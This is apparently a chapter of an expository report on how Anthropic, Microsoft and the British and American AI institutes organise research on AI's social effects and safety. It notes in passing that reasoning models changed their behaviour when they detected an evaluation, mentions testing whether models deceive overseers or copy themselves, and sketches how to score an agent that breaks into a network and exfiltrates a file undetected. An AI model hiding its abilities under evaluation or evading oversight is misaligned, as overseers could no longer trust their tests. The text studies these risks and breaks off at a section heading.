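Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, began with a focus on safety, whereas Google's safety and ethics researchers came from several older groups that managers merged and moved. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not taking safety seriously enough. When they announced the company, they invited applicants who wanted to combine safety research with building larger models "while thinking about societal impacts". Work on societal impacts soon had its own team, which at first was one person.

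### The team and its remit

That person was Deep Ganguli, a computational neuroscientist by training and the research director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to Field's (2025) profile for The Verge, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 convinced Ganguli that AI was advancing too fast to watch from a university. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had been OpenAI's policy director, offered him the job of making sure that AI "interacts positively with people" in everything from private conversations to geopolitics.

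Esin Durmus, who studies language and persuasion, joined in February 2023, a month before Anthropic released Claude. Alex Tamkin became the third member. By late 2025 the team had nine people, in a company of more than 2,000. Saffron Huang had co-founded a non-profit that promotes public input into decisions about technology. Kunal Handa had studied how babies learn concepts as a graduate student, and Miles McCain is an engineer. Judging by Field's profile, few of them came from the critical theory or social studies of technology that shaped much of AI ethics. Anthropic took up some of that field's questions but mostly hired technical and behavioural researchers to answer them.

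Anthropic's societal-impacts team began by describing Claude's effects on people and is now also expected to change them. In an early advert, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, Anthropic wanted someone to measure traits of its systems that mattered to society or policy, and to present the results in publications and policy campaigns. Anthropic later named the economy, wellbeing and education as the main subjects, along with "socio-technical alignment", or what values its systems have. In a more recent advert, the job included using evidence about how people use Claude to improve the model. The team now lists better models and products as one of its two aims on its own page.

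Societal Impacts relies on other teams to train Claude and enforce the rules on its use. Durmus told Field that the team works especially closely with the safeguards, alignment and policy teams. Before the 2024 American elections, for example, Societal Impacts built the tests and ran periodic analyses of how people might misuse Claude, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities. McCain and his colleagues sit a couple of rows of desks away from the trust and safety staff and can raise concerns with them in a shared chat channel. Sitting close together probably made the election work easier.

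### Discrimination and public input

The team's early study of discrimination took its question from AI ethics. Social scientists have long tested employers and landlords by sending them applications that differ only in the applicant's race or sex. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 2.0. They had a language model suggest decisions that someone might hand to AI, such as whether to approve a loan, offer a job or grant parole, and write a short description of a candidate for each. They kept 70 of the 96 descriptions and filled in each with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 questions. A "yes" always favored the candidate. The model was discriminating if changing only the candidate's race changed the probability of a "yes".

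Tamkin and colleagues measured differences in log-odds, with a white man of 60 as the baseline. If the baseline candidate has an even chance of a "yes", a score of +1 means another candidate has a 73% chance. They found that Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over the baseline, and was less likely to say "yes" to people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the description gave only a name associated with a group. Tamkin and colleagues speculated that the people who rated Claude's answers during training may have had unusual preferences, or that the model may have over-learned from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism.

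Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of the effect. When the researchers told Claude that the law forbade it to consider protected characteristics, or that it should ignore them, the average score fell to about 0.15, equivalent to a 54% chance instead of 50%. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the instructions largely preserved the model's judgement.

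The researchers did not retrain the model, so customers would have to apply this remedy themselves. The researchers left open how far anyone should correct discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups, and insisted that a good score would not justify using Claude for high-risk decisions. An ethics researcher would also notice gaps in the test, which used paragraph-long descriptions of imaginary people, did not examine combinations such as race and gender together, and did not show how a human official would use the model's advice.

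The two fields contributed more equally to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), published at FAccT. Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, an alignment technique in which the model learns to follow a written list of principles. Someone has to choose the principles, and until 2023 a small group of developers had done so. That year, Huang and a co-founder of her non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, approached Anthropic about working together, and they agreed to let members of the public write a constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues justify this with Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about values may still accept a fair procedure for choosing them.

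The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, who proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the proposals to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. For each rule, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a rule needed strong support in both groups. Support of 90% in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off, while 95% and 40% would score 0.38.

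Huang and colleagues then trained two models in the same way except for their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public version overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding. The public model's answers were slightly less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions.

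*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) questions how democratic this was, calling the process a kind of rule by the majority. The scoring method protects against a large faction outvoting a smaller one, but only if the software detects the smaller one. A minority spread across both groups could still lose every vote. The researchers also made several decisions themselves. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and they rejected the rule that AI should report illegal activity because they could not implement it by changing a constitution.

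Field reports that Anthropic compared the public's views with its own constitution and "made some changes", but does not say what they were, so the effect on Claude is unclear. The experiment also brought Huang to the team, after Ganguli persuaded Huang to join instead of going to graduate school.

### Studying how people use Claude

Before Claude's release, the team could only try to anticipate how people would use it. Once millions of people were using it, the evidence existed, but it was in private conversations. After consulting engineers and civil society organisations, the team built a system called Clio, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

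In Clio, a language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few people. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes any description that contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final output. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

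Tamkin, McCain and colleagues applied Clio to a million conversations. Programming was the leading use, and conversations in Japanese dealt with elder care more often than other conversations did. Much of the paper is about misuse. Clio revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, so the network was visible only in the pattern across conversations. Anthropic banned these accounts, along with accounts that coordinated to produce sexual content and others that resold access to Claude.

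Clio also exposed faults in Anthropic's existing filters. They wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions and the combat statistics of monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of one group of conversations about role-play without limits. McCain told Field that after the team published these results, Anthropic made Clio an important part of its safety monitoring. This is the best-documented case of the team's research changing how Anthropic runs its product.

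Clio serves both fields, but with different privacy protections. For social research, it hides small groups and prevents analysts from tracing a result to an account. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off some of these protections so that a few authorised staff can find and ban offenders. An ethics researcher who welcomes the first use might well object to the second. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges even the protected version, studying how to extract private information from this kind of output. Clio's designers had acknowledged that several safeguards might fail together, which is plausible because three of the four rely on language models to recognise what is private.

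In early 2025 the team used the same privacy methods to study values. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations from one week in February and kept the 308,210 that required judgement as well as facts. They used Claude to identify the values that seemed to influence its answers, and found 3,307. For example, suggesting that an unhappy employee reshape their role implies that personal agency matters. The most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0%, usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

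The study addressed both an ethics question, whose values a machine expresses, and an alignment question, whether training has produced the intended behaviour. It concluded that Claude mostly behaved as Anthropic intended. The exceptions were passed to the company's safety teams, since an undesirable value in an answer could mean that a user had bypassed Claude's safeguards. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the values Claude identified in a sample. However, Claude was largely grading itself or another version of Claude, so it might miss a shared bias.

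None of these methods shows what happens to people after they close the chat window, which McCain calls a really important limitation. In its largest study, the team tried to find out by asking them. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited users to talk to an AI interviewer about what they hoped and feared from AI. Nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the tension between hope and alarm was mostly within individuals rather than between camps. An Israeli lawyer, for instance, saved time by using AI to review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided.

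That finding is relevant to the dispute between the two research communities because participants did not have to choose between present and future harms. One had lost a job to AI, and another worried about humanity meeting something smarter than itself. But everyone in the sample already used Claude and had volunteered to talk to an AI, so the sample left out people who avoid the technology or are affected by it without their consent.

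Anthropic's use of the interviews has been more cheerful than the interviews themselves. In the foreword to the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei quotes or describes users who had read Shakespeare, cooked with their mother or finally built a computer game add-on. The study's own page includes such stories alongside that of the technical support worker who lost a job.

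### The Anthropic Institute

On 11 March 2026, Anthropic moved its Societal Impacts team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, with two other teams, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). The Frontier Red Team attacks and tests models to find the limits of what they can do, especially in cybersecurity. Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Societal Impacts had helped start this research with an index of how people use Claude at work. The Decoder put the combined staff at about 30.

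Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit. He had run Anthropic's public policy work for more than five years, The Verge reported, before handing it to Sarah Heck. Anthropic's researchers report to a former head of policy, while the current one runs a separate organisation. Google, by contrast, put its responsibility team in the division that handles lobbying.

Anthropic promised that the institute would report candidly on information that only the builders of advanced models have. Its first recruits included Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to study AI and the rule of law, and Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, to connect economic research with model training. In May, Anthropic (2026) set out four research areas: the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems "in the wild", and the use of AI to develop more AI. The last includes typical safety questions, such as how people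 could slow a runaway acceleration in AI research.

The third area of the agenda belongs to the Societal Impacts team. Its questions include whether people lose the habit of critical thinking when they defer to AI, what happens to public knowledge when many people consult the same few models, and how much a constitution influences a model once people are using it. None of them is about discrimination, which was one of the team's first subjects. The agenda still includes ethical questions about surveillance, workers' power and who gains from AI, but the emphasis has moved from how a model treats particular groups to how AI might change whole societies.

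The agenda may also give the researchers a way to influence the company. Anthropic wrote it with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit, and expects the institute's work to inform the trust's decisions. A finding that reached the trust might carry more weight than one that reached only a product manager. Anthropic has so far given no example of the trust acting on the team's research.

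### Relations with alignment research

The alignment team is outside the institute and works on training methods and tests of Claude's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, it also develops the "ideal persona" for the model. Deciding what character Claude should have is partly a moral question, so alignment researchers at Anthropic do some of the work that an ethicist might expect to do. Societal Impacts can measure the values Claude expresses and recommend changes, but it depends on others to make those changes.

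Its newer role is meant to shorten that path by having the researchers who turn usage data into model improvements work with the fine-tuning, safeguards, policy and interpretability teams. People also move between teams. Tamkin, who led the discrimination study and co-led Clio, has joined the alignment team. An experienced researcher who moves brings knowledge of both kinds of work to the new team, but the smaller team loses a member.

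Ethical ideas also reach Anthropic's alignment research through conversations with outsiders. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, May 2026) described talks with philosophers, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal alignment tests. The researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

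There is some evidence of influence in the other direction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, says in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that many recruits arrive sceptical of long-term dangers and then become concerned about safety. He attributes this to seeing how fast the models improve, not to discussions with safety researchers, although it looks like a change that a shared workplace might produce. As a founder, Kaplan is hardly neutral, and sceptics who remained unconvinced may have left or never applied.

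### How inconvenient are the published truths?

Ganguli describes his job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have reasons not to publicise, and telling them to Anthropic's leaders and the public. He told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported by those leaders. His team's publications give this some support. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and advertises its safety, but it published evidence that Claude discriminated by race, gender and age, and a list of things its filters had missed.

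Both findings, however, had a remedy. Customers could add a few sentences to their prompts, and Anthropic could improve its filters, so each paper also showed the company dealing responsibly with a problem. A harder case would be a finding with no easy remedy, such as evidence that a profitable use of Claude makes people lonelier or worse at their jobs. The team has begun to study emotional support and dependence, so it may produce such a finding.

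Anthropic must also approve what the team releases. Public relations staff accompanied Field throughout her visit and did not let her see where the team worked, but such secrecy is normal at an AI company and is little evidence of censorship. The need for approval matters more, because outsiders see only the papers that passed. They cannot tell whether the company has ever blocked one or whether researchers have learned which projects to avoid. Ganguli's assurance is useful evidence about whether the company has blocked papers, but weaker evidence about whether researchers avoid certain projects.

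The team is more clearly constrained by resources. Most members told Field that they lacked time and staff, and most wanted Anthropic to make more use of their research in its products. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026) offered between $350,000 and $500,000 a year, so pay is not the difficulty. The team has better access to Anthropic's leaders than its size suggests. Ganguli meets every month with Kaplan, who co-wrote the discrimination and Clio papers. But Ganguli does not talk regularly to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who once suggested that the team study AI's economic effects without knowing that it already planned to.

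The strongest complaints about commercial pressure come from Anthropic's safety researchers, who work on the company's founding concern. When Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning in September 2026, two colleagues responded (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

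Hubinger and Marks made these criticisms of their industry, and to some extent of their employer, while working there, which suggests that staff can speak quite freely. But speaking freely has not slowed development as much as they think necessary. If researchers in the founders' own field have not managed this, a team of nine is unlikely to stop a product by publishing a paper about it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a writer who follows the company closely, calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

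The pressure may grow now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Shareholders will have a direct interest in what the team says about Claude, and Anthropic will have a new reason to be careful about the wording. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) goes too far in treating the trillion-dollar offering as proof that the company's pious claims are at odds with its conduct, since a company can raise money and still publish honest research.

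Outside researchers could provide a better check than the team's own assurances. In a pilot, Anthropic gave some of them access to aggregate data on how people use Claude. The company can still choose what to share, but the researchers' jobs do not depend on what they find.

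## Microsoft: an ethics team closed and a measurement group formed

Microsoft has divided its research on the social effects of AI among several units, whereas Anthropic put most of its own into one small team. Microsoft calls this work responsible AI, companies' usual term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and harm reduction in AI products. One unit closed in 2023. Another develops ways to measure how AI systems behave, and its method suits the concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety.

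### Who does what

Microsoft's academic ethics researchers work mainly in FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), a group in Microsoft Research's New York laboratory. Microsoft Research's *FATE* lists sociology, anthropology, media studies and law among the fields its members draw on. The group studies the social effects of AI and publishes its findings, but it is not responsible for approving products.

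The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules. It also advises on products that could affect people's legal status or opportunities, injure them, or restrict their human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026.

The AI Red Team attacks Microsoft's systems to find weaknesses, and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Its work covers planting false information in a system's memory and detecting hidden behaviours trained into a model, among other subjects. This work is closer to AI safety and computer security than to ethics. Microsoft also worked with eight outside firms and government institutes on subjects such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so some of its expertise on catastrophic risks comes from people who work elsewhere.

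Until 2023 Microsoft also had Ethics and Society, a team of engineers, designers and philosophers inside the organisation that builds AI products. It helped designers apply the Office's principles. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read the principles and not know how they applied, so the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm their work might do.

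### The end of Ethics and Society

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics team was largest in 2020, with roughly 30 people. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. When one employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery declined but said the team was not going away, because its work would move into the product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was closing the team as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

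Staff said the closure left nobody dedicated to connecting the company's principles with product design. Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Both statements could be true, because a company can employ more people on responsible AI and still lose the few whose main job is to question a design early. Specialists inside a product team also answer to managers who have a launch date to meet.

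The team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns.

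Much of this account comes from unnamed employees, but Platformer also obtained a recording of Montgomery's meeting, which is good evidence of the motive. The dispute was between ethics staff and managers in a hurry. No safety researchers appear in it, so the closure is weak evidence of how ethics and safety researchers got on. It does suggest that reporting through the product organisation made the team vulnerable when priorities changed. FATE, which was in the research division, continued.

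### The Sociotechnical Alignment Center

Hanna Wallach, a computer scientist in FATE, founded the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC) within Microsoft Research in 2022, before Ethics and Society closed, so STAC was not created to replace it. Microsoft Research's *STAC* (2024), a page updated in January 2026, lists ten members. Most are applied scientists, who turn research into tools. Hannah Washington has a doctorate in theoretical linguistics, and Dan Vann previously worked on Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana. The four collaborators listed are three FATE researchers and Sarah Bird, who has led responsible AI work for Microsoft's Azure AI products.

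STAC gives product teams testing methods and tools, and publishes research for outsiders. Its remit has probably grown. Microsoft Research's *Dan Vann*, a staff profile, describes STAC's mission as finding, measuring and reducing fairness problems across Microsoft's products, while the STAC page refers to measuring risks, capabilities and performance in general. The group was still active in 2026, and Microsoft's report from September of that year says its approach to automated evaluations is based on STAC's work.

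### From a disputed idea to a number

That work is based on a paper whose twenty authors include all ten people on STAC's list and several FATE researchers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement. Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, such as democracy or ideology. "Fairness" and "reasoning" in an AI system present the same difficulty, but machine-learning researchers often write a test without first defining the term.

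Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of things people might mean by a term.
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to something people can observe.
- The measurement instruments are the procedures and tools that produce numbers, such as instructions for annotators or software that classifies text.
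- The measurements are the resulting numbers.

Researchers can use DeepMind's three-layer framework to decide where to look for harm and these four levels to define and count it.

Suppose a company wants to know how much of its chatbot's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every view of what is demeaning. To systematize it, researchers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a definition that covers dehumanising or offensive text and threats to people's security or dignity. That definition is still too vague to use for counting, so the researchers look in social psychology and linguistics for specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease.

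Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in one answer. An answer's score is the sum of its indicators. For example, an answer that compares disabled people to objects twice and to a disease once would score 3.

The researchers then develop the measurement instruments. If people will do the counting, the researchers must decide who. Linguists are good at spotting patterns of language, members of the chosen groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers are cheaper but may need more training. The annotators need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to expose disagreements.

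Testers apply these instruments to a set of answers to get the measurements. If three answers score 3, 0 and 1, the total is 4. The meaning of this total depends on where the answers came from. A random sample of ordinary conversations indicates what a typical user will see, while answers to hostile prompts are more useful for designing safeguards. If the chatbot is not yet in use, testers cannot simply reuse questions from another chatbot's users, because what people type depends on the answers they have already received.

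No one can look up the true amount of demeaning text to check the result, so Wallach and colleagues recommend seven kinds of evidence for judging whether a measurement is valid.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example for demeaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the method look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Do the definition and instruments cover the right things? | Disabled people object that the patterns omit calling them "inspirational" |
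| Convergent | Do the results agree with other validated measures of the concept? | Annotators' counts match those of a trained classifier |
| Discriminant | Do they differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores do not simply track hostile language |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already know? | Demeaning answers attract user complaints |
| Predictive | Do they predict something outside the definition? | High scores predict that the user's question mentioned one of the groups |
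| Consequential | What does measuring lead to? | A filter blocks text that disabled users wanted for writing about their own lives |

Writing the definition down makes its assumptions easier to challenge. For instance, adding up the indicators counts a comparison with an object as equally bad as one with a disease, and a critic can object to that without knowing how to program. By contrast, two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers without giving them a full definition, so each worker had to decide, for example, whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype.

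### Measuring a dangerous capability

Wallach and colleagues also discuss mathematical reasoning and the copying of training data, but do not work through an example of a dangerous capability. The same steps could apply to cyberattacks. The background concept ranges from writing a fraudulent email to shutting down a power grid. Researchers might narrow it to whether an AI agent can, without human help, break into a small company's network and steal a protected file. The indicators could be whether the agent gets in, gains administrator privileges, finds the file and copies it out undetected.

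Adding up the indicators would be misleading here, because an agent that completes three of the four steps has not stolen the file. The score for an unaided attack should be 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. But if the concern is a criminal using the agent as an assistant, three steps might be most of the help the criminal needs, and separate scores would be more informative. The researchers therefore have to specify the threat before choosing a scoring rule.

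The instruments might be 40 simulated networks, a time limit and software that checks whether the file has left the network undetected. An agent that succeeded on 12 networks would score 30%. Researchers could compare this score with the agent's results in hacking contests, and check that the test measures more than general programming skill. They would also have to consider whether the agent recognised that it was being tested. Microsoft reports that its researchers found that reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, so a low score might not show that an agent lacks the ability.

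Some researchers have already applied measurement theory to red-teaming, a standard safety technique. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a system do something it should refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that these rates are comparable only if testers define success clearly and choose prompts that fit that definition. If one team asks for insults and another for bomb-making instructions, the lower rate does not show which system is safer. The argument does not apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, where one success proves that a problem exists.

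### From research to product testing

Careful definitions take time, which is a problem for product teams with deadlines. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether AI could draft them. They had OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, both directly and through a process in which several AI agents reviewed research, simulated a discussion among experts and revised their drafts. For comparison, they converted a published definition of each concept into the same format.

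One human expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the three versions from 1 to 5. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. For digital empathy, the direct draft scored 4, the published definition 2 and the multi-agent draft 1. Two experts, who both became co-authors, are too few to establish which approach is best. Converting the published definitions may also have made them less clear. But the scores suggest that systematization is difficult for people as well as AI.

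Microsoft nevertheless built the approach into ASSERT, free software that it released in June 2026. A developer describes in ordinary language how an AI system should behave. ASSERT turns the description into a detailed definition, which developers and policy experts can edit, then generates test cases, runs them and has a language model judge the results. According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, the model's judgements typically matched those of human reviewers 80–90% of the time, compared with about 90% agreement between humans. The behaviours in Microsoft's trials included unsafe health advice, flattery and AI agents' use of tools, which span the interests of both research communities.

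Eight of STAC's ten listed members appear in ASSERT's credits, alongside product managers and engineers. This is clear evidence that Microsoft has brought researchers with close ties to AI ethics into product testing. The evidence that they work with safety researchers is much weaker. Microsoft's internal testing platform includes benchmarks for both biological research capabilities and the fair representation of people, but specialists in each subject could add tests without working together. The measurement paper's authors came from STAC, FATE, other parts of Microsoft Research, and two universities. None of the accounts of these groups describes a joint project with specialists in loss of control.

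The method could still make such a project easier. Safety researchers complain that ethics proposals are too vague to implement, and a systematized concept gives an engineer something definite to test. Ethics researchers could challenge a definition of a dangerous capability without understanding the code that measures it. But people would still have to decide which concept should be measured first and how much money each should get, and those decisions are behind the complaint that AI safety distracts from present harms.

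Another risk is that product teams will adopt the testing without the debate. Wallach and colleagues want people from affected groups to help define what a test measures. In ASSERT, a developer writes the initial description, so those people take part only if someone invites them. People must also decide how to act on even a good measurement. STAC's method could have estimated how often Bing Image Creator imitated living artists, but someone would still have had to argue for delaying the launch, as Ethics and Society might have done. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that better measurements will not necessarily improve how companies develop or use AI.

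## The British and American government AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023. Both governments appointed specialists in catastrophic risk alongside people who study AI's effects on society, much as Google and Anthropic had done. But politicians decide which subjects a government institute covers, and by late 2026 neither institute had "safety" in its name. Britain's had become the AI Security Institute, and America's the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

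### Britain's original remit

The British institute tests advanced AI models and does research, but it does not regulate companies or decide whether they may release a model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four subjects for the institute's first tests. Three are standard concerns of AI safety: whether a model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attacks, and whether it might escape human control, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself. The fourth is societal impacts, which include psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

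The institute's research plans also drew on both fields. It might develop ways to find bias in training data, or to give more people a say in how companies build their models. It might also run "sociotechnical evaluations" to measure effects spread thinly across society, much as researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a month earlier. At the launch, the UK government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control.

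The British institute soon dropped bias from its plans. In February 2024 its chair, Ian Hogarth, published a progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that still listed societal impacts as a subject for testing. Hogarth (2024) described these as how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, and did not mention bias or discrimination. In May 2024 the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published its first technical results, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards, but not societal impacts.

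### The societal-impacts team and the grants

Hogarth's report also announced two new research directors, who joined a third, Yarin Gal. Geoffrey Irving had led a DeepMind team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and is best known for "debate", a method for aligning AI systems more capable than people. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, came to lead the work on societal impacts. Because Summerfield and Irving had the same title, societal impacts and alignment had equal standing at the top, at least formally.

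The government had earlier chosen a research director from AI ethics, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist known for work on algorithmic bias. It announced the appointment in October 2023. Four months later Hogarth wrote that the institute and Chowdhury had agreed to find other ways of working together, partly so that Chowdhury could concentrate on other projects. Hogarth mentioned no disagreement. The institute ended up with a research leader who studies the human mind instead of one who studied biased systems, which may help to explain the societal questions it went on to ask.

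Hogarth measured recruitment mainly by the staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November and January. This measure also favoured frontier AI specialists, since a sociologist who had studied discrimination for twenty years might have added nothing to the total.

The team's early research was a kind of social psychology. In September 2024 it published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like. In a survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human.

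The institute supported a wider range of social research through grants. In October 2024 it opened a programme on "systemic AI safety", meaning the safety of both AI models and the institutions and infrastructure in which people use them. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports an initial budget of £4 million, rising to £8.5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project.

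More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the AI Security Institute chose 20. According to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the winners included Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London, for a project on AI risks in the workplace, and a team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities working on "ethically informed" safety in the public sector. Two projects dealt with privacy, including one on AI that can work out where someone took a photograph. Others studied how AI agents compete and cooperate, which is closer to technical safety research.

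No winning project had bias, fairness or discrimination in its title. The programme still brought the two fields closer together than the institute's own tests did, because it funded philosophers, lawyers and sociologists as well as computer scientists. But most of them worked on separate projects at separate universities.

### From safety to security

The institute opened the grants four months before its name changed and announced the winners two months after. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that oversees his department. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

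Kyle told Onwurah that the department would instead deal with those matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which would support technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which would help organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither programme, as Kyle described it, involves the institute's particular strength, testing the most advanced models before companies release them. The government might therefore learn of a model's biases only once people were using it.

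Kyle explained the change by saying that AI's abilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also said that the public expected such an institute to concentrate on serious dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that Britain could not benefit fully from AI without reducing the risks. Kyle also created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

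Despite the new name, the institute kept its work on loss of control. In his letter, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that AI models could become dangerous without human direction. The change therefore narrowed the institute's remit on ethics much more than on safety.

In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is wrong about the institute's remit, because the government had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first subjects for testing. It is more accurate about the institute's practice. Hogarth had stopped mentioning bias a year earlier and the first published tests were about security, so Kyle was partly confirming a choice the institute had already made.

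The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the main objections from British organisations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, said the government might no longer address the range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a downgrade of ethics and worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

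While Birtwistle's complaint was that the British institute would neglect everything except security, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, worried that it might do security badly. Khlaaf welcomed signs that it might investigate the risks of using advanced AI in defence, but feared that superficial checks would make military systems look safe before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted tests kept separate from partnerships with industry, which Kyle described as a strength in the statement to Parliament.

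Birtwistle's objection is stronger as a criticism of the institute's new scope than as a prediction about the whole government. Another part of the department might handle bias well, especially in systems that are not frontier models, such as software that assesses benefit claims. But the bias specialists would then no longer work alongside the people who test frontier models, even if they kept their budget.

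### What the social scientists went on to study

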